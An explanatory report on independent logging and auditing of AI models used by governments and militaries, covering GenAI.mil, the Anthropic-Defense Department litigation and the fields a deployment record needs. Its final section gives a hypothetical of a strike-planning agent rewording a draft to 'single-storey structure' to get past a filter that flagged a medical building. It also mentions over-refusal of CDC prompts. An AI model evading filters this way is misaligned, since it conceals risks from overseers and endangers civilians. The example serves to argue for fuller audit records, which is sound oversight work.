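# Independent Audit and Logging of AI Models Used by Governments and Militaries

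## What an AI deployment is, and what it means to log and audit one

Governments and armed forces use commercial AI models for work ranging from processing benefit claims to planning military operations. Many of these are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that take a written request (a prompt) and produce a written output. The company that builds or supplies the model is the vendor, and the government body or military unit that uses it is the customer. A deployment is a particular version of a model, with its settings, filters and connected tools, running in a particular place for particular users. If a health ministry's website and an intelligence agency use the same model, those are two deployments, which may have little else in common.

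A log is a record that a computer makes automatically at the time of an event, such as a prompt, an output or an action. An audit is a check of evidence against stated criteria by someone who reports the result to another party. Banks and airlines have used both for decades. The difficulty in government AI is that no single party knows enough. The vendor knows how it made the model but often cannot see how the customer uses it. The customer can see that use, but *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), a study based on interviews with officials, suppliers and academics, found that government bodies often lag behind industry in understanding the technology they buy. A court, a legislature or an inspector may not know how the model was made or how it is used.

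### How much use there is

The best-documented customer is the US Department of Defense, called the Department of War since September 2025. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. The platform began with Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for it in February 2026 (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that the department added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August.

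An official quoted by Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* said that by September 2026 some 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about half a million used it nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official. Both figures can be right only if the officials were counting different things.

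Users sent tens of millions of prompts in the platform's first five months, according to the War Department's May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. In the same release, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks.

Civilian agencies publish a yearly inventory of "use cases", meaning specific scenarios in which they use AI. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The entries vary widely in purpose. Brookings's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 170 Justice Department entries that support law enforcement and 166 Department of Veterans Affairs entries that concern health and medical services.

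This kind of inventory lists purposes but not volume of use, so one entry may stand for ten prompts a year or ten million. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), also lets agencies report ordinary off-the-shelf products in bulk and excludes the Defense Department. The nearest equivalent for that department is the count of 378 use cases, as of February 2026, that its officials gave Congress's audit office (GAO) for its report *Artificial Intelligence*. Even detailed entries have gaps. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed uses that agencies classed as high-impact lacked some of the required information about how the agency was limiting the risks.

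### From the vendor to the person at the keyboard

Government users rarely deal with a vendor directly. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed civilian use cases whose entries identify the developer. Powell and Oswald describe a similar pattern in the British national security market, where several firms may each supply part of one system, and a customer that knows its main contractor well may know little about the firms further down the supply chain.

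In a typical chain, the vendor trains the model and hands over a copy. A host, often a cloud company, runs that copy on its computers. An integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a larger system, connects it to things like maps, message archives and search tools, and may also host it. The user at the end of the chain may not know which model produces the answers. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does by building models and renting out computers.

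The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described one such chain, based on undisputed facts, when it ruled on a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the vendor of the Claude models. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic provides the model to the department or a prime contractor and has no further role in the deployment. It cannot view the department's prompts, alter the running model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and to update it Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. This helps anyone reconstructing events later, because the version name identifies which model was running, but not the settings and tools around it.

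Suppose an intelligence agency uses a language model to summarise intercepted messages. An analyst logs in, opens a file on a foreign arms dealer and requests a summary of the past week's messages. The system now has the analyst's user name, the time, the device and the words of the request. It also has a case number and the legal authority for the interception if the integrator designed it to prompt for them.

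The integrator's software now searches the archive and assembles the prompt that the model will receive, which is usually much longer than what the analyst typed. The prompt opens with standing instructions from the integrator, which the analyst may never have seen, followed by the text of perhaps two hundred messages. A log of only the analyst's words would contain a harmless one-line request. The software could also record the standing instructions, its search and the identity of every message it retrieved.

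When the prompt reaches the host's computers, it passes through the safety stack, the filters and monitoring that run around a model. The host could record any risk score or refusal from these filters, along with the model version and settings. The model then writes the summary. If it is working as an agent, meaning it can use tools and take several steps without further direction, it may first run more searches or open other files, and the system could log each action.

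The summary appears on the analyst's screen. The analyst reads or skims it, corrects a name and pastes two sentences into a report, which a superior reads. Some days later a foreign police force arrests the dealer, or an aircraft strikes a building. The model has no part in these steps, and any record of them is in document systems, message traffic and operational orders, which the host and the integrator may never see. The deployment context (who asked, for what task, under what authority, with which model and settings, and what people did next) is therefore likely to be scattered across several organisations' machines, and some of it was probably never written down.

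### Classification and clearance

Secrecy rules largely determine who may hold these records. Governments classify information by the damage its disclosure could do; the American levels are confidential, secret and top secret. A security clearance is an official decision, after a background check, that a person may see information up to a given level. Companies need clearance too. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret clearance, according to the District Court. To see particular information, a clearance holder must also have a "need to know", meaning a task that requires it. The most sensitive work is done in Special Access Programs, which have their own admission rules.

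The department grades its cloud computing along the same lines. Impact Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled but unclassified information. Level 6 is for information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The tier above is Level 7, a label that Breaking Defense (2026) called semi-official. Harper reported that a senior official said in September 2026 that the most advanced commercial models would go onto the secret and top secret networks and into Special Access Programs.

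A log that contains classified messages is itself classified, so a reviewer must have a security clearance and a need to know before reading it. The organisation that holds the log often has a large say in whether a reviewer meets either requirement.

### Four places a model can run

In the simplest arrangement, the prompt travels over the internet to the vendor's cloud. The vendor holds the prompt and the output while the model runs, and for as long afterwards as its terms with the customer allow. It can run all its safety systems, look for patterns across many users and close an account. The customer has whatever copy its own software keeps. An agency that summarised intercepts this way would be giving them to a private company, so the arrangement suits public websites and office work better than secret material.

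When a model runs in a customer's connected cloud, a hosting company sits between the vendor and the customer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, copies each vendor's software into accounts that only AWS staff operate, as it explains in *Data protection*. The vendor cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or outputs. The data are stored on AWS's machines, but the customer decides, within limits, what stays there.

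Those limits vary by model. AWS's *Data retention* describes several modes, and under the strictest, AWS writes no prompts or outputs to lasting storage. An organisation can lock that setting so that nobody inside it can turn retention on. Some vendors make human review a condition of access. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and AWS staff may read them, though Anthropic does not receive them. Some customers can qualify for an exemption.

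The customer's own log is controlled by a separate setting. AWS can save the full request, the full response and metadata to storage in the customer's account, but this logging is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. If a customer leaves it off and picks a model without compulsory retention, the cloud service may have no copy six months later of what the customer's staff typed. These terms come from AWS's general documentation, and a government contract may set others.

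An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks. Someone brings the model in, and the customer or a cleared contractor runs it on machines inside. The intercepted messages, the summaries and any log of either stay there too. Claude Gov gives an idea of how little monitoring a vendor may be able to do from outside. It has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts, the District Court noted, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. A customer with an air-gapped network can keep excellent records, but it can also delete them, and no outsider would have a second copy to compare.

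Small models can also run on devices in the field, such as a laptop in a command vehicle or a computer aboard a drone, without a reliable network connection. The military unit using the device holds the messages and summaries. Storage is limited and power is unreliable. The commander also has a legitimate reason to keep as little as possible, because an enemy who captured the device could learn whom the unit had been listening to. Reviewers can see any logs only once the device reconnects or someone brings it back.

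### Testing, monitoring, logging and auditing

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and an assurance about one can pass for an assurance about another.

Testing happens before a model goes into service. At the Defense Department, outside cloud providers and the department itself test each new Claude model, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests, according to the District Court. The testers send prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with baselines and with human responses. For the intercept model, they might feed in a thousand old messages and count how often a summary drops a date or invents a name. The result describes how the model behaves on the sample.

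In monitoring, software or sometimes a person checks prompts and outputs while the model is in use, and may raise an alarm or block a prompt or output. A monitor has to decide quickly, usually with little information beyond the text itself.

Logging records what happened without judging it. For example, the system records that a certain analyst sent a certain prompt at 09:14 and received a certain summary. An audit judges whether the analyst should have done so. It usually comes later and starts from a question, such as whether the agency summarised only messages that it had authority to intercept. To answer that question, the auditor needs a criterion, such as a statute or a contract term, and evidence, including the log and the warrants. The auditor also needs somebody to report to.

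A fifth word, "assurance", is common in Britain. Powell and Oswald use it for the processes that establish whether a system does what it should and nothing it shouldn't, complies with the deploying organisation's values, and suits the specific use and the "envisioned deployment context". They want these processes repeated throughout a system's life, which makes assurance closer to auditing than a single round of tests would be. But evidence about the use a customer envisioned is not enough to establish how its staff went on to use the system.

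### A model that passes every test

Suppose the intercept model summarises messages accurately, invents nothing and resists attempts to manipulate it. The vendor's usage policy, the contractual list of things the customer agrees not to do, allows foreign intelligence work but forbids domestic mass surveillance. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) draws the same line for Anthropic, of which Amodei is chief executive. The analyst could use the model to summarise the arms dealer's messages, and a colleague could then use it, with the same settings, to summarise the messages of a million Americans whom nobody suspects of anything. The summaries would be equally good, but the policy forbids the second job because of whose messages they are, how many there are and what authority the agency has to read them. No test of the model measures any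 of these things. In Anthropic's case, the District Court observed that the usage policy for defence work is purely contractual and that the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

Testing offers some protection against misuse, because a vendor can train a model to refuse some requests and testers can check that it does. But the model can base a refusal only on the information available to it. A message in English about a family dinner might come from an American in Ohio or a foreign agent in Vienna, and the text may not show which. Misuse that depends on scale is even harder to refuse. Amodei warned that AI can assemble scattered and individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of a person's life, but a filter that examines one prompt at a time would process only the innocuous pieces.

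Filters can also block legitimate prompts. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to allow use that fitted the agency's mission and expertise. The prompts were apparently legitimate because of who was sending them and why, and the commercial safeguards did not allow for that.

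To tell Monday from Tuesday, someone would need to read a record of what the analysts did alongside the agency's legal authorities. What would that record have to contain? Whom could the vendor, the customer and the public all trust to keep and read it, when the people under review hold most of the evidence? What can be learned from fields that have audited secret or dangerous activity for much longer, such as surveillance oversight, arms control inspection, aviation accident investigation and paid auditing?

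## Who can see how the models are used, and the case for an outside reviewer

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a different arrangement with the Defense Department, and outsiders learned about each in a different way. The facts about Anthropic came out in court. OpenAI published extracts from its contract and its own description of how the arrangement would work. The public knows Google's terms only from press reports, which call for more caution.

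### What each vendor can see

Anthropic could not read the department's prompts to Claude Gov or the monitor's risk scores, which neither side disputed when Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August 2026. The usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks a target by itself. Both limits were purely contractual. If an analyst had broken one, Anthropic would probably not have known unless somebody told it.

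OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a very different arrangement, in which the department uses the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety stack. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Engineers with security clearances help the government's staff, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI wrote that this design would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

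OpenAI is the seller, so its claim to check "independently" can only mean independently of the customer. The claim is easier to believe for some red lines than for others. OpenAI can confirm that its models run only in the cloud, which makes it hard to use them in a drone that must work without a connection. Surveillance is harder to check. The contract forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department understands this to cover "deliberate" tracking. A classifier might flag a prompt full of private messages, but the text would not show whether the analyst had collected Americans' messages by accident or on purpose. Someone would need the agency's orders and warrants to determine that.

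OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to ask for those papers, but the promise to verify appears only in the company's description of the deal. The published contract language has no clause on who receives the classifiers' alerts, how long anyone keeps the prompts, or whom the staff may tell if they find a violation. The agreement also leaves out some of the hardest cases for now by excluding the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement.

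The District Court cited a press report of an internal memo in which Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater". He runs a competitor that was losing the department's business at the time, and OpenAI's published terms are not enough to tell whether he was right.

According to press reports, Google's agreement gives the company no veto over the government's use of its models and requires it to help adjust the models' filters. If the reports are accurate, Google's engineers may learn something about the blocked uses while helping to unblock them.

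| | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the public knows | Undisputed facts in a court ruling | Contract extracts and the company's own description | Press reports only |
| Limits on use | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions | No veto for the vendor |
| What the vendor can see | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Whatever its classifiers and cleared staff can see | Not public |
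| Vendor's control after delivery | None over a running model | Runs and updates the safety stack | Has to help adjust filters |

### The "any lawful use" policy

The Defense Department had worked under Anthropic's two restrictions for about two years. During that time it cleared the company for top secret work and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

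On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request a general policy by instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. Under such a provision, the vendor cannot add its own limits beyond those in the law.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and said the department had other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that the threats contradict each other, because the second would treat the company as essential to national security.

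Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February. It also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and said that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

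### Two rulings under two statutes

Hegseth's designation rested on two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under one of them. Anthropic therefore sued twice on the same day.

The case in California concerned section 3252 of the US military code, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the designation was arbitrary. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Judge Lin noted that the department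 remained free to choose another vendor.

The government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by 2 to 1 in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to, among other things, "deny" its function. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, a vendor is a supply chain risk if it builds a product to decline some of what the customer asks for, even if it has no bad motive.

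Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", so Congress must have meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She wrote that the law was not intended for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

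The two courts can both be right about the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit stated that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But they disagree about free speech. Judge Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

The exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C.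 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### What the judges made of trust and opacity

The government's written reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the department would be operating a "black box" (a system whose inner workings its users cannot inspect) under the control of a hostile party.

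Anthropic answered the claim about tampering with evidence that it has no access to a model once the department is running it. The government offered nothing to rebut this, and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. Judge Lin wrote that the remaining issue was "trust", and found that the department's distrust grew out of Anthropic's statements to the press. She added that the government had not explained in its record why the tests run on each new Claude model would miss a hidden bias.

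The D.C. Circuit's majority was less reassured. Anthropic trains restrictions into each version of Claude, and the court said the department will need new versions because it cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". A vendor without an off switch can therefore still influence how later versions of the customer's model behave. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court also relied on past events. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing government users' tasks more than once, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

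That operation shows what people argue about when they have no shared record. Michael reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and the contractor as the software company Palantir. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Judge Lin could not tell from the government's record whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the task or something else. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to the use.

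A log of the operation could have shown what users asked Claude to do and whether it refused anything. The two sides would have had less to argue about if both had trusted the person reading the log. But no log could have shown what the executive meant or how Anthropic would train its next model. An audit of use would therefore help more with the vendor's doubts about the customer. Addressing the customer's doubts about the vendor requires testing each new model.

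### The argument for an outside reviewer

The case for bringing in somebody else rests on four claims:

1. Some limits on how governments use AI matter enough to check.
2. The vendor cannot provide the check. A vendor that cannot see the use cannot vouch for it, and one that can see it has a commercial interest in what it reports.
3. The customer cannot provide the check either, because it would be judging itself.
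4. So someone else has to.

The argument also applies outside the United States and to civilian agencies. A tax office that uses a model to choose whom to investigate raises the same problem, with less secrecy. But the objections are strongest for military use.

### Who sets the limits

Many people who supported the government in the Anthropic dispute would object that in a democracy, elected leaders control the armed forces, and voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of a software company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

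This is a serious objection to letting vendors write the rules, and Anthropic conceded part of it when Amodei's public statement of 26 February accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the objection doesn't apply to checking whether people follow the rules. Even "any lawful use" excludes unlawful use. The department's contract with OpenAI cites the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the department's own directive on autonomous weapons. A reviewer could use only criteria like these, which come from the Constitution and the government, without consulting a company's usage policy.

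Outside review can even strengthen civilian control. Members of Congress, who are also elected, need a reliable account of the armed forces' surveillance to tell whether they are obeying the law on it. A defence secretary whose orders are relayed through many people likewise needs a reliable account to tell whether those orders are being followed.

A reviewer who checks only for lawfulness has to accept whatever the law allows. Amodei told the department that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might buy personal data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and use a model to build profiles from it. Two days after announcing its agreement, OpenAI added a clause that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans with purchased data, evidently because the general references to existing law had left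 some doubt. An audit cannot close such a gap in the law, but it could show lawmakers how often an agency uses it.

### Why the vendor is not enough

A supporter of OpenAI's arrangement could reply that the vendor is the best reviewer available. It knows the model better than anyone, and it already has staff with security clearances close to the work. A surveillance scandal could also damage its reputation and drive away customers and employees. OpenAI has said that it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms.

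Falling out with the government can be expensive for a vendor. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures, if they stood in full, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If OpenAI's staff came across something that looked like a violation, they would have a strong reason to prefer an innocent explanation, and the contract's references to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance would usually leave room for one.

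Companies do not always put commercial interest first. Anthropic accepted the loss of a very large customer rather than give up two restrictions. But that disagreement was about the wording of a contract, which the company could read. Anthropic cannot see how the department uses its models, so it has never been able to report a violation from its own observation.

Vendors that try to see more may also face a legal obstacle. The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may "extract data" from a product or manipulate it to "surveil" its use. The D.C. Circuit's majority required no bad motive, so a vendor that copied a customer's prompts to its own computers without permission, even to check for abuse, might count as a supply chain risk. No court has ruled on this, and the problem would not arise if the department had agreed to the monitoring, as OpenAI says the department has. A vendor's ability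 to see how the government uses its model will therefore probably depend on the government's consent.

The vendor's evidence is still useful. A reviewer would want the classifiers' alerts, and would need the vendor's help to understand why a model refused a request or made a particular mistake.

### Why the customer is not enough

The objection to an outside reviewer is that the law and existing oversight are sufficient. The Defense Department has lawyers who review operations and an inspector general who investigates misconduct. Congressional committees control its budget, and people can sue it. OpenAI relies partly on this system, citing laws that "heavily restrict" the department's domestic surveillance as one reason it is confident that its models will not carry out mass surveillance.

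Even with laws that define what a reviewer should check, someone still has to do the review. A court can act only on the evidence the parties bring, and a person whose messages a secret model has summarised will rarely know there are grounds to sue. A congressional committee that asks how the department uses AI will mostly receive the department's own account.

The Anthropic litigation is a small example of what an outsider can add. Department officials sent Hegseth a recommendation with Michael's memorandum attached, and he signed. The claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model passed through all of these steps. It failed only when the government had to defend it before a judge against an opponent who knew the technology. Judge Lin also found no sign that officials had considered less drastic measures, as the law requires them to.

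This is only an illustration, because the department was judging a supplier and not its own use of AI. The D.C. Circuit examined much of the same material and found "ample support" for the exclusion. Outside reviewers can disagree, but both courts made the government give its reasons to judges it could not dismiss.

People who say that existing oversight suffices are right that the outside reviewer need not be a new institution. An inspector general, a court or a committee's staff could do the job if they had access to the records, enough technical skill and enough independence from the people under review. If they already have all three, existing oversight does suffice, though it still has to be used.

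### Seeing, controlling and vetoing

The fourth claim does not quite follow from the first three, because even if the vendor and the customer are both poor reviewers, a third party might be worse. It might understand less, leak secrets or depend on the customer for every document it reads. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, has proposed one framework for outside review, and inspectors in other fields have had to deal with the risk of exposing secrets. Whether a suitable reviewer exists is a practical question that we can't settle by argument alone.

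Another worry is that a reviewer would end up with power over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting to "seize veto power" over them, and a body of outside auditors might seem no better. It helps to separate three things that the dispute tended to run together:

- Seeing is having access to records of how people use a model.
- Controlling is being able to change what the model does, by retraining it, adjusting its filters or switching it off.
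- Vetoing is being entitled to forbid a particular use.

Anthropic could not see how the department used its models or control a model once it was running. It did control the training of the next version, which is what troubled the D.C. Circuit. Its two restrictions gave it something like a veto on paper, but it had no way of knowing when to use it. OpenAI says it has some ability to see and control how its models are used, and it can end the contract after a violation. Google reportedly has no veto, and any control it has over the filters comes with a duty to help adjust them.

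An outside reviewer needs the power to see how the models are used, but neither of the other two powers. In practice the three can be hard to separate, and much depends on when the outsider gets involved. Michael's evidence that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" was a December 2025 meeting where, according to his declaration, the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the red lines. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. Still, officers understandably disliked the idea of calling a company in the middle of an operation. Review after the operation avoids that problem because there is no longer anything to approve.

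It also matters who receives the findings. If a reviewer reported violations to the vendor, and the vendor could then withdraw the model, the audit would indirectly give the vendor a veto. Reporting to the defence secretary, a court or a committee of Congress would avoid this, since they already have the authority to stop an operation or change the rules.

Even a reviewer with no formal power would influence behaviour. An officer who expects an auditor to read the log next year may avoid a use that is lawful but would look bad. An audit is partly meant to discourage unlawful use, but discouraging lawful use is a drawback. Clear criteria that officers can read in advance would reduce this effect. The reviewer could also have too little influence, because a customer can easily ignore someone who can only write reports. A right to publish, or to insist on a written answer, would make the reviewer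 harder to ignore without giving them the power to stop any use.

### Speed

Armed forces buy these models largely to work faster, so a check that slowed them down could defeat the purpose. Judges take this kind of concern seriously. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while its case against the Department of War continued. The court was reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

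Logging itself should cause little delay. The computer makes its record without anyone waiting for it, and an analyst who summarises intercepted messages might spend a few seconds entering a case number and a legal authority. If the agency already requires analysts to have such an authority, they would only have to write it down.

The larger burden comes later, when reviewers ask questions. The people who can answer them are often the experienced staff a unit can least spare. One solution is to preserve the records from the start but postpone the questions until the operation is over. The postponement would need a time limit, or a customer could avoid review indefinitely by saying the operation was still going on.

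Review also happens only after the event, so if a model helps select the wrong building and an aircraft destroys it, the audit comes too late for the people inside. Preventing the first such mistake depends on commanders, military lawyers, testing and filters. The reviewer's role is to find out what happened, so that the unit does not repeat the mistake and people outside the unit can learn about it.

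## What the record of a deployment has to contain

A reviewer who arrives months after a strike or an arrest can work only from what people and machines recorded at the time. Almost every computer system keeps a log, but the review depends on which facts the log contains. One way to decide which facts it needs is to write down everything about a single session and then remove details from that account.

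### One session, field by field

Suppose an army headquarters uses a language model to help plan air strikes. An intelligence officer gives it a list of eight sites and asks for a ranking by how likely each is to hold rocket launchers. The integrator's software searches the headquarters' files, the model returns a ranking, a more senior officer approves the site at the top, and an aircraft bombs it that evening. A full record of this invented session might look like this:

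| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| User and role | Captain A, intelligence officer, brigade headquarters | Who asked, and did they have permission to use the system? |
| Stated task and legal authority | Propose sites for tonight's strikes; operation order 14 and its rules of engagement | What was the work for, and which rules applied? |
| Model version and settings | Model 3.1, with the setting for random variation at 0.7 | Which system produced the answer? |
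| Standing instructions | Integrator's version 12: rank by military value, leave out sites on the no-strike list | What instructions did the model receive before the officer's? |
| Prompt | Request to rank eight sites, sent at 13:52 | What did the officer ask for? |
| Retrieved documents | 41 reports and images, including a 19-day-old photograph of site 5 | What information did the model have? |
| Tool calls | Map search; no-strike check, which failed for site 5 and then succeeded with a four-day-old copy of the list | What did the software do along the way? |
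| Filter decisions | One low-level warning, "possible civilian site"; no block | Did any safeguard react? |
| Output | Site 5 first, with "high confidence"; site 2 second | What answer did the officer receive? |
| Human decision | Major B opened the ranking at 14:06:10, approved site 5 at 14:06:50 and rejected site 2 | Who decided, and how long did they take? |
| Action that followed | Strike on site 5 at 19:30; strike report 88 | What did the answer lead to? |

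The officer typed the task and the legal authority, so that entry is only the officer's claim. A reference number lets a reviewer check the claim by looking up operation order 14 and seeing whether it covered these sites. If the form accepted free text instead, officers would soon enter vague phrases like "operational need".

The record also has to include the model version, which is easy to overlook. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language models that trade on financial markets, notes that vendors update hosted models without notice, so the configuration a customer tested may not be the one running. Even on an air-gapped network, the integrator can change the instructions and search software around the model. The version also serves as a proxy for what the model absorbed in training, which nobody can log directly. An old news article in the training data that called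 site 5 a barracks could affect the ranking even if none of the 41 documents described the site that way.

The record should show both when the officer opened the ranking and when they made a decision. Major B spent 40 seconds on it, which may be enough for an officer who has studied the sites all week but is far too little for one who hasn't. Without the opening time, a reviewer wouldn't know to ask whether the major had spent long enough. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for logging AI agents, also keeps the approval request that the approver saw. If the major's screen showed the ranking without the filter's warning, a reviewer can learn much less about the major's judgement from the approval.

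Blank entries are ambiguous. A blank under "filter decisions" could mean that the filter found nothing, that someone switched it off, or that the software lost the entry. The software should write "no warning" when the filter runs and finds nothing.

### What disappears with the context

Suppose the record contains only the prompt, the output and the time of each, about what an ordinary chat history holds. A week later, a newspaper reports that site 5 was a clinic.

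The model ranked a clinic first with high confidence, and the full record suggests that outdated inputs may be the reason. The photograph was 19 days old and the no-strike list was four days old, so the clinic may have opened, or been added to the list, too recently for the model to have any information about it. A reviewer who saw only the ranking and the confidence would probably blame the model, but retraining it would not fix outdated inputs. The headquarters would need more recent photographs and a list that updates automatically.

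Deleting any of the other fields does similar damage. Without the standing instructions, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model was told to leave out protected sites. Without the human decision, the reviewer cannot tell whether an officer approved the strike, and without the legal authority, they cannot check whether the strike stayed within it. If the last field is missing, nothing in the record connects the ranking to the bomb, and the reviewer may never open this session.

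*Auditable Agents* (2026) states the general point formally for rules that a computer could check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking a log against such a rule can show that the system complied, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question undecided. If the rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the question is always left undecided, however many events the log contains. Nian, Yuan and colleagues call this "not a deep result", but it means that an agency that doesn't record who approved what cannot check its approval rule from its log, even if it logs ten million prompts.

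The list of fields in the record should come from the rules governing the deployment. If only an officer of major's rank or above may approve a strike, the record needs the approver's name and rank. If the agency may use only messages it had authority to intercept, the record needs to identify each message and the warrant that covered it. Writing this list before buying the system is much easier than dealing with a missing field during an inquiry.

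### Agents that take many steps

The targeting session had one prompt and a few tool calls, but an agent may take thousands of steps over hours or days. Its prompt and final output can look the same whether or not something went wrong in between.

Suppose the headquarters has an agent that writes strike proposals. A filter rejects its draft for site 5 because the draft mentions a medical building. The agent changes the description to "single-storey structure" and resubmits the draft, which the filter accepts. The officer's request and the finished proposal look the same as if the filter had never rejected anything. Nian and colleagues describe an office version of this problem, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email and the agent then sends a modified one with a human's approval. An auditor who sees only the approved email cannot tell whether the agent evaded the policy.

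Running the agent again will not show what it did the first time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent may act differently on a second run. The databases it searched will have changed, and some actions, such as sending an order, are unsafe to repeat.

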